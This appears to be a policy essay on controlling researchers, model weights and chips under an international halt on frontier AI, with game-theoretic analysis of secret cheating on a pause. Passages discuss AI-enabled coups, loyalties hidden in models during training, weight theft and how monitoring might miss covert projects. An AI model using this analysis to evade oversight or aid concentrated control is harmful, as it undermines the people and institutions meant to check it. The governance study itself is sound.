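A second case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans. Security cameras had filmed an engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested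 him on 9 October, days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors say he had been in touch with a Saudi royal, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court has ordered him to stay in custody. He has pleaded not guilty, according to a November 2026 report by Ifeng.

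Neither case involved model weights, as far as anyone has reported, but people with authorised access have leaked weights before. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked a version of a Mistral model.

AI companies are recruiting more people to counter insider threats. The recruitment-data company Revelio Labs counted 33 hires or openings for this work at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and 22 at OpenAI, up from nine, according to 虎嗅网. Some of the recruits come from American intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want tighter controls on which employees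 can access sensitive information.

### From people with knowledge to people with access

Ding was a software engineer, and Law360 describes the accused OpenAI employee as a member of a product team. A list of the few hundred people most critical to frontier research might well have left out both. As models take over research, the people who most need watching are increasingly those with access to something valuable, whether or not they could have invented it.

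| Person | While people do the research | Once models can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor of training methods | The hardest person for a secret project to replace | Still useful, mainly to a project with many chips |
| Engineer who can copy weights | Could give away one model | Could give away the equivalent of a research staff |
| Engineer who maintains training software and experiment records | Could help a team that already has experts | Could supply much of what the weights leave out |
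| Operator of a large cluster | Of little use to a group without experts | Could supply the main thing that a group with stolen weights lacks |
| Supplier or customer with access to company systems | A possible source of secrets | A possible route to the weights |

Access is easier to control than knowledge. A company can record who opens a file, require two people to approve a copy, and cancel an employee's access on the day they leave, but it can't make them forget what they know. Controls on access can end when the job does, leaving a former employee free to travel, teach and work elsewhere. Controls on a profession might not allow this.

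But this works only while the weights are private. Once a developer publishes them, anyone who can download a file has access, and the only list of people still worth keeping is perhaps one of those who own large clusters. AI systems can also have access. When Claude diagnosed the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, it had access to the company's cluster, and a background check on the engineer who asked for help would not have covered what Claude could do there.

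### Researchers as witnesses

Regulators may want former researchers to share information even if they no longer worry about what those researchers know. Former researchers may hear that somebody is recruiting, recognise an unusual method in a published model, or know which colleagues have suddenly stopped answering messages. Whistleblowers are among the best sources on secret projects, but heavy restrictions could make them less willing to come forward.

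Punishment has this effect most directly on people inside a project, who would be confessing to a crime by reporting it. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that states consider treating deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If a secret project had 20 members, each with a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 33 percent. If harsher penalties halved both the number who joined and each member's chance of reporting, that chance would fall to about 10 percent. The penalties would then have to stop about 26 percent of such projects from starting just to keep the number still running undetected after a year from rising. These numbers are also made up. Guaranteeing immunity to the first person to report could remove much of the problem.

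Travel limits conflict with another incentive, the asylum that Scher would offer whistleblowers, because a researcher who needs permission to go abroad can't easily claim it. Limits like China's, which extend to some executives' families, would help a government running a secret project keep witnesses at home.

Company secrecy creates a similar conflict. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The alleged offence was mishandling confidential information (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, 2026). Whatever happened in this case, a security team that looks for employees sending documents out of the company will find whistleblowers as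 well as spies.

Staff often know about problems long before outsiders do. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that some employees had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The public learned of this only after the bugging case. Researchers will probably tell interviewers less if the same regime also punishes them and stops them from travelling, though nobody seems to have measured how much less.

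### Would ordinary security vetting be enough?

Governments already vet people who handle dangerous secrets, and AI companies could do the same for anyone with access to weights or training systems. Scher describes existing practices that a regime could borrow. American defence contractors must give cleared employees insider-threat training. Companies run software on work devices to detect unusual data transfers, and secure government facilities ban personal phones. Every employee of the CIA and the NSA takes a polygraph test, despite doubts about its reliability.

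Such vetting inside an AI company would probably do more to stop leaks than restricting the whole profession, and would affect fewer people. It would have to continue after hiring, because Ding had been at Google for about three years when his thefts began, and the recorder appeared at OpenAI about 14 months after the accused engineer joined. It would also have to cover senior people. 虎嗅网 reports that security teams at AI companies have no veto, and that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk that a foreign power might compromise an executive.

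Vetting need not mean excluding foreigners. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that checks based on individual risk would let American laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. Excluding foreigners could also undermine a halt, because a researcher whom a monitored company turns away may find work somewhere with no inspectors.

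Vetting applies only to people who want access to something. It doesn't cover a retired expert approached by a secret project, or an academic with a new idea and a few ordinary computers. A regime would still need some contact with such people, but voluntary contact and a safe way to report might work better than a licence or a travel ban.

Vetting also cannot expose a government that is itself breaking the agreement. A security clearance identifies people who will keep that government's secrets, and a covert national project would use clearances to choose its staff. Loyal employees can still report violations if their leaders tell them to. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter, and they produced almost 700 pages of reports. Scher cites the order as a precedent for leaders telling their staff to report violations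 of an AI agreement. But Schlesinger wanted to find out what his agency had done, and the leaders of a secret AI project would not have that reason to give such an order because they would already know.

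## What should an exclusive development regime do as research is automated?

The reasons to worry about researchers differ among a regime that bans frontier AI development for everyone, one that permits a single joint project, and a government or company that only wants to stay ahead.

### A halt, a joint project and a lead

Under a global halt, thousands of capable people lose the work they do best, and the regime has to stop them from using their skills to make the compute limit less effective. Controls on those people achieve less once a model can do the research. A halt also allows no lawful project that could stay ahead of someone who cheats, so it has to prevent forbidden research almost everywhere. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped without making others stop, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

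A joint project can hire many of the experts who might otherwise work elsewhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, similar to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946. Under those American plans, an international authority would have run the dangerous parts of atomic energy itself. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that the authority also do research, partly so that its staff would know enough to recognise cheating.

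Automation reduces the number of experts a joint project has to hire and makes those left outside less dangerous, but it makes the project's member countries more dangerous to one another. A country that quit with a copy of the model would take home the equivalent of the whole research staff, rather than only its own scientists. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a design from earlier work in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can stop development by withholding its key. This would stop a departing member from using the shared chips, but not from running copied weights on its own chips.

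A state or company with a lead has the strongest reason to keep its researchers from leaving, because its lead shrinks when rivals learn from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at the start accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Halving diffusion would add 2.9 months to that time, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would add 1.5.

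Gan derived these figures from targets in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured them. They do suggest that secrecy helps a leader a lot. But Gan doesn't separate what leaks through departing staff from what leaks through papers, products or theft. As models take over research, the leader loses less when an employee leaves and more when someone copies its files. A stolen AI model could also close most of the gap at once, whereas in Gan's model diffusion closes it gradually.

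### The argument for stopping early

A regime only has to police training until someone trains a dangerous model, after which it also has to police the running of models. Scher and colleagues apply this argument to models that could directly cause a catastrophe and to models that can substantially automate AI development, which could find methods efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware. They therefore want the halt to begin before either kind exists.

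In the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. He says that a research ban is relatively easy to verify while inspectors can focus on people. Once AI systems do most of the research, inspectors must find out whether anyone is running certain models or asking them about AI development. Delay also gives governments time to prepare to evade a ban. A government that expects inspectors to collect its chips in a year has a reason to build a secret data centre now.

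Barnett classifies the failure of research restrictions as difficult to reverse and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to automate AI research. He also doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return before passing it.

There is a case for delaying a halt. Finke notes that broad restrictions give up potential benefits of AI, which is why most proposals expect the restrictions to end. A later halt would also leave people with better models for safety research. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as his main example, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They would pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Models could do the research by 2035, so the pause would begin in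 the conditions that Scher and colleagues most want to avoid. The pause would depend on declared compute, audited data centres and open research.

Scher and colleagues answer that early research-capable systems might be unable to solve the safety problems of superintelligence, or might be untrustworthy. This is a good reason not to count on automated safety research, but it doesn't show that such research would fail. Their argument about timing is strong on verification but weaker on politics, because much of what would persuade governments to stop is evidence that models can already do dangerous things.

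### How far the point had passed by December 2026

Whether AI has reached that point depends on how the point is defined. The draft agreement's commentary refers to AI that can "substantially automate AI development". By the end of 2026, Anthropic's models were completing about a quarter of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, and OpenAI was selling a model it rated High for self-improvement. The best closed models had therefore probably met the commentary's description or come very close.

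Nobody had shown that any model could pass the stricter test of doing most of the work with little or no expert direction, but the trend leaves little time. Anthropic reported that the length of software tasks models could complete with 50 percent reliability was doubling about every four months and had reached 12 hours by roughly March 2026. Extending that trend to December gives about 57 hours, or nearly a week and a half of full-time work for one person.

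The spread of model weights may matter more than the exact date. If open-weight models took their usual three to seven months to match GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched in mid-November, an equivalent would become available for anyone to download sometime between about February and June 2027. A regime that began in December could still prevent this by stopping open-weight releases.

Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. If so, governments should plan for the late start that the draft agreement was meant to avoid.

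### What to do with models that already exist

A regime could order developers to delete unpublished weights, lock them up or let people use them under supervision. None of these options works once developers publish the weights.

If deletion worked, it would remove the danger completely, along with the temptation to restart the model in a crisis. But Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads many copies across different chips and saves many intermediate versions, and a developer that wanted to keep one could extract it much more easily than an outside thief could. If a model had been in 500 places and inspectors were independently 99.9 percent sure that each was clear, they would be only 61 percent sure that no copy survived (0.999^500). An honest country would also have destroyed its own copy while remaining unsure about its rival's. Deleting spare copies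 and old intermediate versions still makes sense, because each could be stolen and few people need them.

Locking a model up means keeping its weights in a few guarded places and running it only for approved safety research, if at all. This preserves an expensive model and lets governments change their minds later, but it also leaves them a means of cheating. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that keeps its chips could try to build superintelligence soon after abandoning the agreement, whereas one without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Access to a stored model that can do AI research would shorten the time to superintelligence further. The country where the model is stored could seize it, and guards can do nothing about a copy stolen before they arrived.

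Supervised use would be the easiest option for the public to accept. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI, and a regime that left existing services running would avoid much of the opposition this dependence would create. But its inspectors would have to check what people asked the models to do, and Barnett thinks containing dangerous models this way may be prohibitively difficult.

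A regime starting now would probably need to treat unreleased and released models differently. It could lock up the strongest unreleased models, since few people outside the companies depend on them yet. It could leave models already on sale in use, but guard their weights and block their use for AI research. Some users would get around the block, but many people already benefit from these models, and the regime would lose support it needs for everything else if it withdrew them.

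### Why a pause may get harder to keep

Gan asks how long two rival governments could sustain a pause if each suspected the other of cheating. His model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so it describes a late halt. It makes these assumptions:

- Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year.
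- The follower starts six months behind and would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.
- Both governments prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would gain most by advancing in secret while the other waited.
- Monitoring costs both governments money, and every violation it finds is real.

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. A secret programme launched in month 24 starts as far behind the leader as one launched on the first day, but it has sixteen times as much compute, which makes its research four times as fast. It therefore takes less time to catch up, and the leader has less time to notice and respond.

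| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a calculation about incentives. Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the rival never answers. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month and the victim has *w* months to respond, the chance of escaping detection in time is e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

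1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Monitoring costs each government 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* can't exceed 0.0556. The response time must therefore be at least 6.89 months, and it falls below that in month 18.9.

Better terms can make the pause last longer. If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research and inspectors could verify it, a pause would be worth slightly more to both sides and could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend it to month 31.8. The agreement doesn't collapse at that point, because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

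Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. If compute doubled every three months, the 18.9-month limit would fall to 10.9 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin at the original monitoring cost. The model also treats being overtaken as a defeat, even though in Gan's simulation a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the final milestone first.

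Deterrence also provides only weak protection here. With the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That might be tolerable if cheating only shifted the balance of power, but not if one success could cause human extinction. By Gan's formula, reducing the success rate to 10 percent would cost each government about 5.2 at the start, more than three times the most it would pay.

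Gan's model leaves out much of what makes automated research difficult to control. It has no human researchers, so it can't show what containing them would achieve. It also omits small groups working with copied models and the theft of the leader's weights, which could cut the catch-up time to almost nothing. It treats the cost of detection as fixed, but a secret project that needs fewer people has fewer potential informants. If that raised the cost of each finding by about 74 percent, neither government would accept the agreement even on the first day.

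In the model, the response time shrinks because chips accumulate, so slowing chip production would preserve it without restricting researchers. Article VI of the draft agreement lets its governing council limit annual chip production to replacements and modest growth. The world's AI computing power has also grown more slowly than Gan assumes, recently increasing about 2.6-fold in a year, compared with fourfold in the model.

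### Who can object inside the sanctioned project

A project that uses models for most of its research needs fewer staff, which makes it easier to keep secrets. It also has fewer people who could refuse an order, object to it or tell somebody outside. A leader who wanted to misuse the technology would have to persuade or deceive many people in a company with thousands of researchers, but might need only a handful of engineers in an automated project.

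Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make a similar argument about whole countries. People who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and AI could take over the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused. They worry about AI systems loyal to a single leader, loyalties hidden in a model during training, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems. A sanctioned monopoly creates exclusive access by design and removes the rival developers whose models might help people expose or resist an abuse.

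Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, since it centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good defence of a halt, under which nobody would have such a system, but a weaker defence of a sanctioned project. Their conditions for ending the halt include a single, globally monitored project, which would bring back the problem of concentrated power unless governments had solved it in the meantime. They suggest that world leaders could make solving it another condition.

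Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, sees this danger in what companies already do. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he objects to Anthropic using its best model for frontier research because this widens its advantage. He argues that a company that wanted to slow AI's self-improvement should stop using its top model for that work and give everyone else access to it, and that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But the second-best company could use the model to catch up and overtake, which would advance the frontier. Gan simulated a related rule, in which the leader's researchers must use an older model. With a follower racing behind, the rule raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 87 percent in his scenario. Howard doesn't favour slowing down and would rather open the technology up. That would spread power more widely, but it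 would also give research-capable models to the people an exclusive regime is trying to exclude.

Secrecy and accountability conflict less if the project separates access to the weights from access to the instructions its leaders give the models. Very few people should be able to copy the weights, but far more could have the job of reading the instructions, which is much less dangerous. Overseers from several countries could read the instructions and results at a secure site without handling the weights.

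Some of them could work there permanently. Scher notes that the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The overseers would learn some of the project's methods. Members of a joint project could accept that, but a state protecting a lead would find it much harder to accept. The overseers would also have to read a great deal, probably with help from AI systems that the project's leaders had not trained.

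Models could in principle refuse orders themselves. Anthropic suggests that future models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not make it safe. But a project's leaders decide how to train its models, so they could train that refusal out more easily than they could change people from outside the project.

### Anthropic's conditional pause and its critics

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development down or stop it for a time. If reliable verification systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and agreement on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The company thought pausing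 alone would mostly change which developer was in front.

This statement describes what Anthropic expects to do, and the conditions may never be met. It also concerns only a few frontier developers. As research is automated, rivals would want proof that these developers had stopped using models for research as well as training new ones, and a group working with copied weights would not be party to the pause. Still, Anthropic, a leading developer, has publicly accepted that it might pause and has promised to work on the verification it said was missing.

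Some critics doubt Anthropic's motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially days earlier to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The article also overstates Anthropic's position by saying it called on the major laboratories to slow down. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the post was more strategic marketing than a concrete plan. A commercial motive is a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its word, but it doesn't change how hard verification is.

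Others think no such regime could work. Enderle argued that governments would find scattered computing resources, private data centres and algorithmic research far harder to track than nuclear facilities. This objection is strong for small clusters but weak for very large ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the race can't slow down and calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

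*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives a more specific reason for doubt. In the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so steering development may be more feasible than restricting it. The paper recommends international research on AI safety, starting with bringing Chinese experts into existing forums, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. If the paper is right about hardware, a halt can only delay superintelligence, though a delay of several years might be worthwhile. Its recommendation also conflicts with strict controls on researchers, since Chinese experts who need permission to travel can't easily join those forums.

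### Which controls to put first

The order of controls should follow what an outsider still lacks, which changes as models take over the research.

| Controls on | Before models can do most research | While models do much of it | After models can do it without experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Most weight, alongside large clusters: contact, interviews and other work for leading researchers | Concentrate on people who can copy weights, open training records or run large clusters | Vet insiders and protect witnesses, and lift most limits on everyone else |
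| Models | Prevent anyone from training a research-capable model | Most weight: stop releases and guard the strongest weights | Guard weights that remain private |
| Chips | Register large clusters and track new production | Slow the growth in chips and find smaller clusters | Most weight once weights have spread, down to clusters that can run one capable model |

A regime could decide which column applies by comparing novices with experts, an experiment nobody has yet published. If novices who were competent programmers and had a capable model needed more than ten times as much chip time as experts to reach the same result, or failed to reach it, expertise would still be scarce. If they needed less than twice as much on several kinds of problem, including some without a scoring program, the regime should assume that research had been automated. These cut-offs are only examples, and somebody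 would have to repeat the test with every major new model.

Based on the evidence of late 2026, a regime starting in January 2027 would begin in the middle column. On the first day, it should stop developers from publishing the weights of their strongest models, because publication can't be reversed. In the first weeks, it should find out who can copy those weights and sharply reduce their number. It should also start registering clusters and offer rewards and immunity to anyone who reports a secret project, including electricians and chip dealers.

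Over the following months, the regime would put overseers inside the companies and limit chip production. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and offering them remote access to large data centres instead, which would keep new small clusters from forming. The regime would still find it worthwhile to interview researchers with experience of very large training runs, but it would have no good reason to restrict the travel of everyone who had published on machine learning.

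If a research-capable model leaked, the regime would immediately have to switch to the policies in the last column. It would lower the 16-chip limit and focus its searches on small clusters, though it should expect to miss some. Further limits on ordinary researchers would do little to contain the leak.

Governments would also need to plan the order in which they lift the halt's restrictions. Finke points out that a compute limit is simple to relax, because governments can raise it whenever an agreed condition is met. With automated research, a higher limit would allow larger training runs, and the resulting models could speed up the search for better methods. Governments should raise the limit in small steps and test the new models before each increase. They could lift the remaining restrictions on researchers early, but should keep the register of chips until the end, because they would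 need it if they had to reimpose the halt.
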